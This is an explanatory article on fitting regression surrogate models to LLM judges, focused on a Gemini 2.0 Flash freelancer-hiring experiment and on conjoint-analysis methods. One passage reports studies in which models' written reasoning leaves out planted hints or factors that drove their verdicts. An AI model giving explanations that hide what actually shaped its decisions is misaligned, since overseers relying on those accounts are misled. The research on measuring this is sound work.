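# Linear surrogate models of LLM judgements: coefficients, R² and additivity

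## Scoring models, attributes and linear regression

A linear surrogate model of an LLM judge is a regression equation that predicts the scores of a large language model (LLM) from the attributes of the items it scores. Researchers fit such equations to learn, for instance, how much a job candidate's experience affects the score compared with the candidate's skills or daily rate. Each coefficient describes the effect of one attribute on the score, and R² describes how closely the equation fits the scores overall.

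An LLM judge, or scorer, is a language model that reads a description of a candidate, an essay or another model's answer and gives a verdict on it. The résumé-screening paper *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) lists the usual forms of verdict: a score for one case, a ranking of several, or a choice of the best from a set. The form affects how much there is to analyse. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared verdict formats on the same résumés after removing three required qualifications or adding three preferred ones. Scores out of 100 were the most sensitive to these changes, ahead of coarse grades and pass/fail verdicts. An attribute is any property in which the candidates differ, such as experience, and a level is one value of that attribute, such as 5 years.

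### What the prompt and the written reasons leave open

The instructions given to a scorer often don't specify how to weigh these attributes. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for a hiring probability from 0 to 10 and a justification of at most two sentences, and left the weighting to the model. A longer prompt with a rubric only partly solves this problem. As Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeProfile*, a rubric names the criteria but leaves the judge to decide their relative importance and resolve conflicts between them.

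They fitted weights to the choices of 21 LLM judges between pairs of responses, using 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. Even when every judge's equation used the same attribute comparisons as input, the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.575. Noise is unlikely to explain the differences, because weights fitted to separate halves of the same judge's data agreed closely, with reliabilities above 0.9.

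Writing the desired weights into the prompt works in some settings but hardly at all in others. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimated how the European Court of Human Rights had weighed the features of past cases, and did the same for a set of German credit decisions. They then described each feature to the models as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, and compared the models' fitted weights with the institution's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. On the court cases, the descriptions raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity from −0.21 to about 0.70. On the credit cases, none of the five models exceeded 0.21. All five predicted the credit decisions little better than chance, so the difficulty of the task may partly explain the low similarity.

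A scorer's explanation can leave out factors that influenced its verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and planted hints are artificial. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports examples without any planted cue in which the reasoning omits important parts of the decision, though it doesn't estimate how common they are.

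*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the scoring of candidates. Smaller models from four families chose between two profiles with four attributes each and named the attribute that mattered most. In 61.0% of cases, the named attribute was the one with the largest contribution in an equation fitted to the model's earlier choices. Some of the mismatches are near ties, since disagreement was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. So the stated reasons are informative, but one cannot infer the weights from them. The two kinds of weight therefore need separate terms. A stated weight is the importance the scorer says it gives an attribute when asked, and a fitted weight is the attribute's coefficient in a surrogate model.

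### Regression on categories

To obtain fitted weights, a researcher varies the candidates' attributes, collects a score for each candidate and regresses the scores on the attributes. In a full factorial design, the candidates cover every combination of attribute levels. The standard regression method is ordinary least squares (OLS), which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors.

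Many attributes are categories rather than quantities, so they enter the equation as indicator variables. An indicator equals 1 if the candidate has a certain level and 0 otherwise. Indicators can also be useful for numerical attributes. If experience of 1, 5 or 9 years enters as a number, the step from 5 to 9 years must have the same effect as the step from 1 to 5. With indicators, each level has its own effect.

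One level of each attribute, the reference level, gets no indicator, so an attribute with three levels has two coefficients. If every level had an indicator, the indicators of an attribute would always add up to 1, duplicating the constant term, and infinitely many sets of coefficients would give the same predictions. The reference levels together make up the reference profile. The constant term, or intercept, is the predicted score of this profile, and every other coefficient is the predicted change in score when one attribute moves from its reference level to the level marked by that coefficient's indicator.

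Consider four candidates who differ in experience (5 years or 1 year) and in skills (matching the job or not). The reference profile has 5 years and matching skills. Let x₁ be 1 for a candidate with 1 year of experience, and x₂ be 1 for a candidate whose skills do not match. The surrogate model is

predicted score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

| Candidate | Experience | Skills | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
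| A | 5 years | match | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 5 years | no match | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 1 year | match | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 1 year | no match | 1 | 1 | 5 |

OLS gives a = 8, b₁ = −2 and b₂ = −1. The prediction for D is 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, which is D's actual score. The other three predictions are also exact, so all four residuals (actual score minus predicted score) are zero. A scorer like this is additive, meaning that its score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each attribute. Unsuitable skills lower the score by one point, however much experience the candidate has. If the researcher had used D as the reference profile, the intercept would be 5 and the coefficients +2 and +1, with the same predictions.

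Now suppose the scorer gives D a 3 instead of a 5. Unsuitable skills still lower the score by one point at 5 years of experience (8 against 7), but they lower it by three points at 1 year (6 against 3). This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. The old coefficients still fit A, B and C exactly but predict a score for D that is two points too high, so the sum of squared errors is 4. OLS reduces this sum to 1 by spreading the error over all four candidates, with a = 8.5, b₁ = −3 and b₂ = −2.

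| Candidate | Score | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 7 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| D | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The skills coefficient of −2 is the average of a one-point and a three-point penalty, so it is wrong for both groups. The experience coefficient is wrong for the same reason, and the intercept differs from the score that the reference candidate received. Skills matter more when experience is short, but this shows only in the signs of the residuals, not in the coefficients or the intercept.

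A researcher who suspects an interaction can add the product of the two indicators as a term. The equation 8 − 2x₁ − x₂ − 2x₁x₂ reproduces the four changed scores exactly, and its last coefficient means that D loses two points more than the sum of the separate penalties. But with four coefficients, the equation can fit any four scores exactly. A real test needs many more candidates than coefficients, or held-out data, which are cases not used in the fitting.

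The usual measure of fit compares the squared residuals with the total variation in the scores:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the score of candidate i, ŷᵢ is the prediction for that candidate and ȳ is the mean of all scores. R² is the share of the variance in scores that the predictions account for. It is 1 when every prediction is exact, and 0 when the equation does no better than predicting the mean for every candidate. In the changed example, the mean is 6 and the squared deviations from it are 4, 1, 0 and 9. R² is therefore 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93, which is high given that the equation does not capture a threefold difference in the skills penalty.

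### When the scorer chooses between two options

OLS suits scores on a scale. If the scorer instead picks one of two candidates, the outcome is 1 for the first candidate or 0 for the second, and the equation has to predict the probability of a 1. A plain weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which makes no sense for a probability. It also gives an attribute the same effect everywhere, although a candidate who already wins 95% of the time has little left to gain. OLS remains a usable shortcut while the probabilities stay near the middle of the range, but the usual choice is logistic regression, which keeps the weighted sum and applies it to the logarithm of the odds:

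log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

In this equation, p is the probability that the scorer picks the first candidate, and each d is the difference between the two candidates on one attribute. The constant b₀ captures any general preference for whichever candidate comes first in the prompt. If a coefficient is 1, a one-unit advantage on that attribute raises p from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.95 to 0.98. Fitting selects the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable, instead of minimising squared errors. The model is additive in the log-odds, but an attribute's effect on the probability still depends on the other attributes.

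Freedman and Toni used this equation. They coded low, medium and high levels as −1, 0 and 1, so each difference d lay between −2 and 2. They showed the models every pair of profiles in both orders and sampled each prompt three times. On held-out problems, the equation predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight was 11% less accurate. The same method works for a yes-or-no verdict on a single candidate, such as the one-word callback decisions that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) collected from fourteen models. In that case, the candidate's own attributes replace the differences.

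### From human judges to language models

Psychologists developed this approach to study human judgement. Egon Brunswik's lens model of 1952 describes how a person judges something hidden, such as another person's intelligence, from visible cues that are each somewhat unreliable. It covers both how the cues relate to the truth and how they relate to the person's judgement. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace how Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgement in 1955. Hammond drew on a study in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. Regressions fitted to each clinician's judgements of 39 patients predicted the judgements of the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85.

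Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, modelled a judge's judgements as a weighted sum of cues, with weights that minimise prediction error. He also presented an interaction model made of products of the cues. He asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance, and compared these stated weights with the fitted ones. He used the word "paramorphic" because an equation may predict a judge well without matching the process behind the judgements.

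The term "policy capturing" comes from Lackland Air Force Base in Texas, where researchers around 1960 wanted to assign recruits to jobs so as to maximise their value to the Air Force. Nobody could tell them what each person was worth in each job, but counsellors made such assignments all the time, so the researchers proposed to fit regressions to the counsellors' judgements and use the predictions to fill in the missing values. Joe Ward, one of the researchers, describes this work in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). In the same collection, Tom Stewart explains that policy capturing models only the judge, generally on cases whose attributes are uncorrelated by design, whereas judgement analysis also models the environment and uses familiar, representative tasks. By that standard, a factorial experiment on an LLM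 scorer is policy capturing. Weller and Barkett come closer to the full lens model because they fit one equation to the institution's decisions and another to the LLM's.

Marketing researchers developed a similar method called conjoint analysis. Consumers rate, rank or choose among products that differ in price, brand and other attributes, and the analyst infers how much they value each level of each attribute. The name comes from conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. Paul Green and Vithala Rao applied it to consumer judgements in 1971.

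In machine learning, the judge being studied is a program. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one to describe it. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes many small changes to one input, records the complicated model's output after each change, and fits a linear equation that holds near that input. Hoffmann and colleagues cite LIME as a precedent for their hiring study, but fitted their main equation to all the candidates at once.

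## How Gemini 2.0 Flash weighed freelancers

Malt is an online marketplace, based in Paris, where companies look for freelancers. Hoffmann and colleagues, who all worked there at the time, presented their hiring experiment at a workshop on recommender systems in September 2025. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart, 2026) describes a ranking model for Malt that learns to reproduce an LLM's scores, because the LLM is too slow and expensive for live searches. If the LLM gives too much weight to an attribute, the ranking model can learn the same error, so Malt has a practical interest in how LLMs score people. But the weights from the hiring experiment don't transfer directly to that system, because the prompts differ. The system's prompt asks how suitable each freelancer is and defines six points of the scale in words,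 while the experiment's prompt asks for a hiring probability and defines no points.

### Profiles and briefs

The experiment used invented candidates, all full-stack developers, who program both the visible part of a website and the server behind it. Each profile combined ten attributes, with levels based on real data from the marketplace.

| Attribute | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Name | European male, European female, Arabic male | 3 |
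| Weekly availability | full-time, 3 days a week | 2 |
| Preferred place of work | on-site, remote | 2 |
| Size of past employer | large, small or medium | 2 |
| Industry of past employer | banking, e-commerce | 2 |
| Experience | 1, 5 or 9 years | 3 |
| Education | bachelor's, master's | 2 |
| Daily rate | €300, €350, €400, €450, €500 | 5 |
| Skills besides JavaScript | Node.js (match), NestJS (close), Angular (distant) | 3 |
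| Reputation on Malt | no projects, or 1 or 5 projects with or without a badge | 5 |

The researchers left out Arabic female names because they are very rare among Malt's full-stack developers. Job titles as well as names could indicate gender, since French job titles often have a masculine and a feminine form. The sample profile, for "Marie", uses the feminine form in its headline.

The other half of the input was a project brief, the job description a client posts. The 16 briefs covered every combination of four two-level attributes: the recruiter's gender, the size of the company, whether the work was on-site or could be remote, and whether it was full-time or part-time. The briefs were otherwise identical. Every client was in banking and insurance, offered €400 a day for six months, and wanted Node.js and 5 years of experience.

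In real data, experienced freelancers probably also charge more and have completed more projects, so it would be hard to tell which of these attributes affected the score. A full factorial design removes such correlations by pairing every level of each attribute equally often with every level of the others. Many of the resulting profiles would be rare on the marketplace, but Hoffmann and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to isolate the effect of each attribute, not describe typical freelancers.

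The researchers report matching each of 10,800 profiles with all 16 briefs, which gave 172,800 pairs. They chose Gemini 2.0 Flash because it was inexpensive, could handle French and was already used on the platform. The prompts, all in French, cast the model as an expert in matching freelancers with projects and asked for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, where 2.5 means 25%. The model scored every pair three times. Although the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0, the three scores differed in 2.48% of pairs, but never by more than 1 point. The regression used the mean of the three scores.

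### The regression and its matching variables

The surrogate model is an OLS regression with one row for each pair:

scoreᵢⱼ = α + Σₖ βₖxᵢₖ + Σₙ δₙmᵢⱼₙ + εᵢⱼ

Here i is the profile and j is the brief. The x variables describe the freelancer alone, such as education or gender. The m variables describe how the freelancer compares with the brief, such as whether the skills match. α is the intercept and ε is the error. The reference profile is a presumably strong candidate from the majority group: a European man with a master's degree, a high reputation, past work for a large company in the client's industry, and a perfect match on skills, experience, rate and working arrangements.

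Most of the matching variables vary only with the freelancer's profile, because every brief has the same requirements for experience, skills and daily rate. For example, every brief requires 5 years of experience, so a freelancer with 1 year is below the requirement in all 16 pairs. The briefs do differ on place of work and weekly availability. A preference for remote work counts as a mismatch only if the brief requires work on-site, which happens in one pair out of four. This variable is the product of a profile attribute and a brief attribute, so the equation already contains an interaction. The model adds up the effects of matches and mismatches, but it is not additive in the raw contents of the two documents.

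The standard errors are clustered by brief because pairs with the same brief may share part of their error. Clustering changes the estimated uncertainty of the coefficients but not the coefficients themselves.

### The coefficients

The largest effects come from experience and reputation.

| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 1 year of experience | −2.25 |
| 9 years of experience | +0.07 |
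| No projects on Malt | −1.19 |
| One project on Malt | −0.56 |
| Distant skills | −0.69 |
| Close skills | −0.3 |
| Daily rate off target (largest effect) | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work, brief requires on-site | −0.50 |
| Part-time availability | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Smaller past employer | −0.05 |
| Past employer in another industry | −0.04 |
| European female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
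| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Marie, the sample profile, has 1 year of experience, NestJS instead of Node.js, one completed project and a rate of €450. She has a master's degree, has worked for the insurer AXA, and is available full-time and on-site. The paper equates 0.026 points with 0.31% of the baseline, which implies a score of about 8.4 for the reference profile. The equation subtracts 2.25 from that score for experience, 0.56 for reputation, 0.3 for skills and 0.3 to 0.5 for the rate. Marie's score is therefore about 5, and more than half of the loss comes from experience.

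Having four years less experience than required lowers the score by 2.25 points, but having four years more raises it by only 0.07. The regression shows this difference only because each level of experience has its own indicator. Separate indicators matter even more for the daily rate, because the score is highest at the client's €400 and falls on both sides. If the rate had been entered as a number of euros, the two sides would have largely cancelled out, and the rate would have looked almost irrelevant.

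The penalty for low rates is harder to explain than the penalty for high ones. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the model treats a low rate as a sign of inexperience or low confidence, and they quote one of its justifications: "rate is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience". They also point out that a low rate may reflect strategy or an urgent need for money, in which case a recruiter who rejects the candidate loses a good one. The regression shows that low rates lowered the score in this experiment, whatever reason the model stated, but it doesn't show why.

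The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation, at least for high rates. According to the paper, a question about the probability of hiring may lead the model to account for whether the freelancer would accept the project. Someone who normally charges €500 might turn down €400. Asking about quality or fit instead could therefore produce a different curve from the same profiles.

For reputation, the first signs of activity matter most. One completed project removes about half of the penalty for having none, and the badge raises the score about as much as several projects do. The names have almost no effect on the average score, but the paper's subgroup regressions find small differences between groups in how much other attributes count.

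### What the authors conclude from an R² of 0.90

The scores range from 3 to 9, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. (The sentence in the paper appears to end in "9.8", but the 8 is a footnote number.) The paper attributes the absence of very low scores to the design, since even the weakest profile is minimally relevant to the project, and the absence of a 10 to a cautious scorer.

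The regression has an R² of 0.90. Hoffmann and colleagues write that the model behaves, in this context, "as if it applies a weighted sum of profile attributes". They use OLS as a convenient way to summarise average effects and don't assume that the LLM follows a linear model internally. But they claim that the coefficients are causal, meaning that changing an attribute in the profile changes the average score by the stated amount. This claim rests on the experimental design and would hold even if R² were much lower.

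In a footnote, the paper treats R² as an indication of how well an additive linear model approximates the scoring, not as a measure of predictive accuracy. The footnote also compares the regression with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees and can pick up interactions that nobody specified in advance. The forest's R² on its training data is 0.93, a gain of 0.03 over the regression. From this small gain, the paper concludes that some interactions may exist but that the LLM's evaluation logic is "largely additive in practice". How well the comparison supports this conclusion depends on how the forest was trained and on which interactions could exist despite such a small gain.

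Random variation between runs can explain very little of the remaining 10% of the variance, because the three scores agreed in more than 97% of pairs. Most of it must come from systematic features of the scoring that the equation does not capture, such as interactions or the model's tendency to give round scores.

The paper repeats the experiment with freelancers who write search-optimized website texts, using different skills and e-commerce instead of banking as the main industry. R² was 0.865. Skills mattered much more than they did for developers, although the paper notes that this may be due to the particular skills chosen. The inverted U for the daily rate reappeared but was weaker. Female names lowered the average score significantly, so the near-zero result for developers is not a general property of the model.

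According to the paper, the R² for the second occupation suggests that Gemini 2.0 Flash has "a similarly additive structure in its decision-making process". The experiment records only inputs and scores, so the evidence supports the more cautious "as if" wording instead.

### 10,800 profiles or 21,600?

The number of profiles in the paper does not match the list of attributes. A full factorial design needs as many profiles as the product of the numbers of levels:

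3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 21,600

The paper gives 10,800, exactly half. The total of 172,800 pairs doesn't show which figure is right, because it is just 10,800 times 16. Removing one of the five two-level attributes would give 10,800, but the paper describes all five as varying and reports an effect for each. The list of levels may contain a mistake, the count may be wrong, or the researchers may have used only half of the combinations.

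The last possibility would matter because a design that omits combinations can mix up the effects of different attributes. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, illustrates this with three two-level attributes. The levels are coded as −1 and +1, and the design uses only the four combinations in which the third code is the product of the first two. The coefficient of the third attribute then measures that attribute's effect plus the interaction between the other two, and no analysis of these four cases can separate them.

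Suppose a scorer ignores the third attribute and gives a 7 when the codes of the first two are the same and a 5 when they differ. On the four selected cases, the equation 6 + x₃ predicts every score exactly. The third attribute gets a coefficient of 1 even though it has no effect, and the additive equation gets an R² of 1 even though the scores depend only on the interaction between the first two attributes. With all eight combinations, the same regression would give three coefficients of zero and an R² of 0.

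The Malt experiment is unlikely to have gone wrong so badly. With five two-level attributes, one can choose half of the combinations so that each main effect is mixed only with an interaction among the other four attributes, which is probably tiny. A random half of the 21,600 profiles would also leave the attributes almost uncorrelated. In both cases, the penalty of 2.25 points for too little experience would hardly change. The paper's small interaction effects, some only one or two hundredths of a point, are more likely to be distorted. The paper's argument that its design guarantees complete coverage of the attribute combinations also fails if half of them are missing. A list of the profiles used would show which combinations, if any, are missing.

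### How human recruiters rated similar profiles

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed testing human recruiters with the same method, but did not do so in their study. Two of them have since worked on a related experiment. *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market* (Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) asked 348 recruiters on a large European freelance platform to rate 25 invented profiles each. The platform was Malt, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance. The recruiters had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used the ratings to recommend real freelancers to them.

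Recruiters answered two questions about each profile: how interested they would be in hiring the person, assuming the person would accept, and how likely the person was to accept. The prompt for Gemini may have combined these two considerations. Higher rates reduced the recruiters' interest, but mainly in the upper half of the range. The rate made little difference in the lower half, so recruiters showed no clear equivalent of Gemini's penalty for cheap freelancers. Recruiters also thought freelancers with higher rates were less likely to accept an offer, which fits the suggestion that expected refusals contribute to Gemini's penalty for high rates.

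The results are closer on other attributes. Recruiters valued experience and completed projects. A preference for remote work had little effect on average, but there was some evidence that recruiters who needed someone on-site penalized it strongly. Female and male profiles attracted similar interest. So did profiles with Middle Eastern or North African names, although recruiters rated these people as slightly less likely to accept.

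The sizes of the effects are harder to compare. A first completed project raised the recruiters' interest by 12% of a standard deviation, while the lack of any project lowered Gemini's score by about 90% of one. Human ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the listed attributes, so the two standard deviations do not measure the same thing. The two studies also used different profiles, occupations and ranges of rates. Deschamps and colleagues did not include an LLM, so whether Gemini's weights match those of recruiters remains untested.

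### Limits of the experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues call their work an early-stage position paper and note that they tested one model with one prompt, in French, mostly on one occupation. Different wording or a different task could change the weights. When they asked Gemini to rank three freelancers instead of scoring them separately, skills mattered more and experience less.

They also warn that their profiles are tidier than ordinary résumés and describe some attributes in more detail than others. The sample profile, for example, gives Marie's experience twice, as "0–2 years" and as 1 year in the section on past jobs, but her daily rate only once. The repetition may have contributed to the large coefficient for experience. In the sample brief, 5 years of experience is "preferred", but in their list of the brief's attributes it is a minimum. Gemini's penalty of 2.25 points looks harsher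 if the 5 years were only a preference.

According to the declaration at the end of the paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the datasets as well as scoring them. The paper does not discuss how this could affect the results. It does not undermine the comparison between levels, because the factorial design still determines which attributes each profile contains. But a model may respond differently to text written in its own style, so profiles written by human freelancers could produce different weights.

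It may no longer be possible to repeat the experiment exactly. It ran through Google's Vertex AI service. Google (2026) shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in a separate service, the Gemini API, on 1 June 2026, so a repeat there would need a newer model. In July, Google also deprecated the Gemini API's temperature setting, which the researchers had used to keep the scores stable, so a new version of the experiment would have to measure the variation between runs again.

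## What a fitted coefficient measures

In the hiring experiment, the regression estimates a penalty of 2.25 points for having 1 year of experience instead of 5. This is an average over all the profiles in the experiment, so Gemini may have deducted more or less from individual candidates. The same scorer could have produced a different coefficient with a different set of profiles.

### An average over the other attributes

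In a full factorial design, the coefficient of a level is the mean score of all profiles with that level minus the mean score of all profiles with the reference level. In the earlier example of four candidates with an interaction, the two with 1 year of experience scored 6 and 3, a mean of 4.5, and the two with 5 years scored 8 and 7, a mean of 7.5. The difference is −3, which matches the OLS coefficient. The comparison is fair because both groups have the same mix of skills.

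Political scientists call this quantity the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, defined it for experiments in which people rate or choose between profiles, for example of presidential candidates or immigrants. In simplified notation, the effect of changing an attribute from level t₀ to level t₁ is

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σₜ E[Y(t₁, t) − Y(t₀, t)] · p(t)

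Here t is a combination of levels of all the other attributes, p(t) is the share of profiles with that combination, Y is the rating or choice, and E averages over respondents. If respondents choose between profiles, t also includes the attributes of the rival profile. With a single LLM that scores one candidate at a time, E averages only over repeated runs. The result is then the score at t₁ minus the score at t₀ for each combination of the other attributes, averaged with the weights p(t).

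The AMCE's definition does not require an additive scorer. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that respondents might follow a strict order of priorities or settle for any profile that is good enough, and the AMCE would still be the attribute's average effect. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, spell out the proof that OLS recovers the AMCEs. If the researcher assigns the attributes independently, the indicators of one attribute are uncorrelated with those of the others, so each attribute gets the same coefficients as in a regression on that attribute alone. That regression reproduces the mean score at each level, and the differences between these means are the AMCEs. The proof fails for real texts, in which attributes are usually correlated.

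Hoffmann and colleagues describe each coefficient as the change in score when a candidate deviates from the reference profile. This description is exact only if the scorer is additive, and their subgroup regressions contain a small counterexample. Replacing a European male name with an Arabic one raised the score by 0.001 on average over all profiles, but lowered it by 0.026 for candidates who matched the brief perfectly. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points milder for Arabic names, which more than offset that reduction. These effects are tiny on a 10-point scale, but they show that an average effect and the effect at the reference profile can have opposite signs.

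### The mix of profiles

The researcher, not the scorer, determines the weights p(t). Suppose an attribute adds 2 points for candidates who also have attribute B and subtracts 1 point for those who do not. If half of the profiles have B, the coefficient is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5. If only a fifth have B, it is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. With these two sets of profiles, one researcher would report a reward for the attribute and another would report a penalty, although both studied the same scorer.

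De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) show in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that the gap between two such coefficients equals an interaction multiplied by a difference between distributions. In the example, B raises the attribute's effect by 3 points and the share of profiles with B drops by 0.3, so the coefficient drops by 0.9. For an additive scorer, the interaction is zero, so the mix of profiles doesn't affect the coefficient.

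De la Cuesta and colleagues illustrate how a coefficient depends on the distribution of the other attributes, using an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 respondents each chose one candidate from each of ten pairs of invented political candidates. Every level of every attribute was equally likely, so two-thirds of the Republican profiles were pro-choice or neutral on abortion, a position held by only 3 of the 296 Republicans then in Congress. Under this uniform distribution, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points. When de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the other attributes the distribution found among actual Republican legislators, being a woman lowered the chance by 1.98 points, and with the distribution found among Democrats, it raised the chance by 5.69 points. For presidential candidates, women faced similar penalties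 under all three distributions, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

The new estimates come from experiments simulated using a regression with all two-way interactions, so they depend on that regression being approximately correct. An analysis of the original responses found effects in the same directions, but with much larger standard errors. De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore prefer to draw the profiles from a realistic distribution from the start. Researchers who know only how common each level is, and not which levels tend to occur together, can draw each attribute separately if they assume that no three attributes interact.

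The choice is less urgent with a complete grid of LLM scores, because the researcher can calculate an attribute's effect within each combination of the other attributes and weight the results by how common that combination is in practice. Malt could do this with data on its own freelancers. For example, a third of the invented profiles have 1 year of experience. If 5-year profiles replaced enough of these to reduce the share to a tenth, the coefficient for Arabic names would fall from +0.001 to about −0.016, given the interaction of 0.071. Reweighting can't estimate effects at levels missing from the grid, such as 3 years of experience.

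Researchers disagree about which distribution should be the default. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving all combinations equal weight unless there is a strong reason not to, partly because researchers could otherwise pick weights that exaggerate the effect they want to find. De la Cuesta and colleagues found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals used equal weights, and that fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their distribution. But equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how the researcher divides an attribute into levels. Only one of Malt's five reputation levels has no completed projects, so equal weights give 80% of the invented freelancers a track record. Equal weights are reasonable for exploring how a scorer reacts to unfamiliar combinations, but measuring how an attribute affects the people who actually apply requires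 weighting combinations by how often they occur among those people.

### From coefficients to importance

A coefficient compares two levels of an attribute, but a claim such as "experience matters most" is about the whole attribute. There are several ways to derive such a claim from the coefficients. Hoffmann and colleagues rank attributes by their largest coefficient. To compare tasks and occupations, they also divide the absolute value of each coefficient by the sum of all the coefficients, so an attribute's total share depends on the sum of its own coefficients.

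Other measures account for how often each level occurs. The standardised weight is the standard deviation of an attribute's contributions to the predicted score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For an attribute with two levels, the numerator is the absolute value of the coefficient times the standard deviation of the indicator. The square of the standardised weight is the attribute's share of the variance. In a balanced design, these shares add up to R².

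The table below applies the measures to four of the attributes in the Malt experiment, using the published coefficients and the scores' standard deviation of 1.3. The daily rate figures are approximate because the paper's text gives only a range for some of the daily rate coefficients.

| Attribute | Largest coefficient (absolute) | Sum of coefficients (absolute) | Standardised weight | Share of variance |
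|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 2.25 | 2.32 | 0.83 | 69% |
| Skills | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Daily rate | 0.52 | about 1.6 | about 0.14 | about 2% |
| Prefers remote work, brief requires on-site | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3% |

Experience comes first on every measure, but its lead over skills ranges from a little more than twofold to about fourteenfold. The daily rate is second of the four by summed coefficients, third by largest coefficient and last by share of variance. Summing raises the rate's rank because it has five levels and therefore four coefficients. Its share of variance is low because four out of five profiles miss the target rate and all lose a similar amount, so the rate lowers most candidates' scores but does little to separate them.

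In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose between two applicants in 10,000 pairs. They ranked nine attributes by a different measure, likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well the choice model fits with and without an attribute. Employment plans ranked first for both models, as they did for the human participants in an earlier experiment. But GPT-4 also rejected almost every applicant who had once entered the country without authorization. The record of earlier trips still did not rank first, presumably because most profiles had a different travel history. An overall ranking can thus understate an attribute that is decisive for a minority of candidates.

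All these measures depend on which levels the researcher chose. If Malt's experiment had included only candidates with 5 and 9 years of experience, the largest coefficient for experience would have been 0.07. Experience would have ranked next to the difference between a bachelor's and a master's degree (0.06) instead of first, even though Gemini's scores for the remaining profiles would have been the same.

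In marketing research, the choice of levels can also affect the respondents themselves. Hainmueller and colleagues mention the "range effect" and the "number-of-levels effect", in which an attribute gains weight because its levels are further apart or more numerous. An LLM that sees one profile per prompt cannot be affected in this way, because the prompt doesn't show the experiment's other levels. The choice of levels then affects only the calculation, and a researcher can avoid the problem by stating the levels. For example, "1 year instead of 5 lowers the score by 2.25 points" stays true whatever other levels the design includes, as long as the mix of the other attributes stays the same.

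### What AMCEs say about preferences

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference, even if every respondent is rational, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* Political scientists nonetheless often read a positive AMCE as a sign that most voters prefer the attribute.

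For example, suppose five voters choose between candidates who differ only in whether they are local and whether they support a new road. Three voters mainly want the road and prefer a local candidate only as a tie-breaker. The other two mainly want an outsider and prefer a candidate who supports the road only as a tie-breaker. Each candidate faces a randomly drawn opponent, and voters toss a coin between identical candidates. Being local raises a candidate's chance of winning the vote of each of the first three voters by 25 percentage points, and lowers it by 50 points for each of the other two. The AMCE is (3 × 25 − 2 × 50) / 5 = −5 points, although three of the five voters prefer a local candidate when everything else is equal.

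Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, accept this result but argue that the AMCE should reflect how strongly people care as well as which level they prefer, because real candidates almost never differ in only one respect. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but this would hardly affect an election. The AMCE measures the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever form the voters' preferences take. In the earlier example, local candidates get 5 points less of the vote on average.

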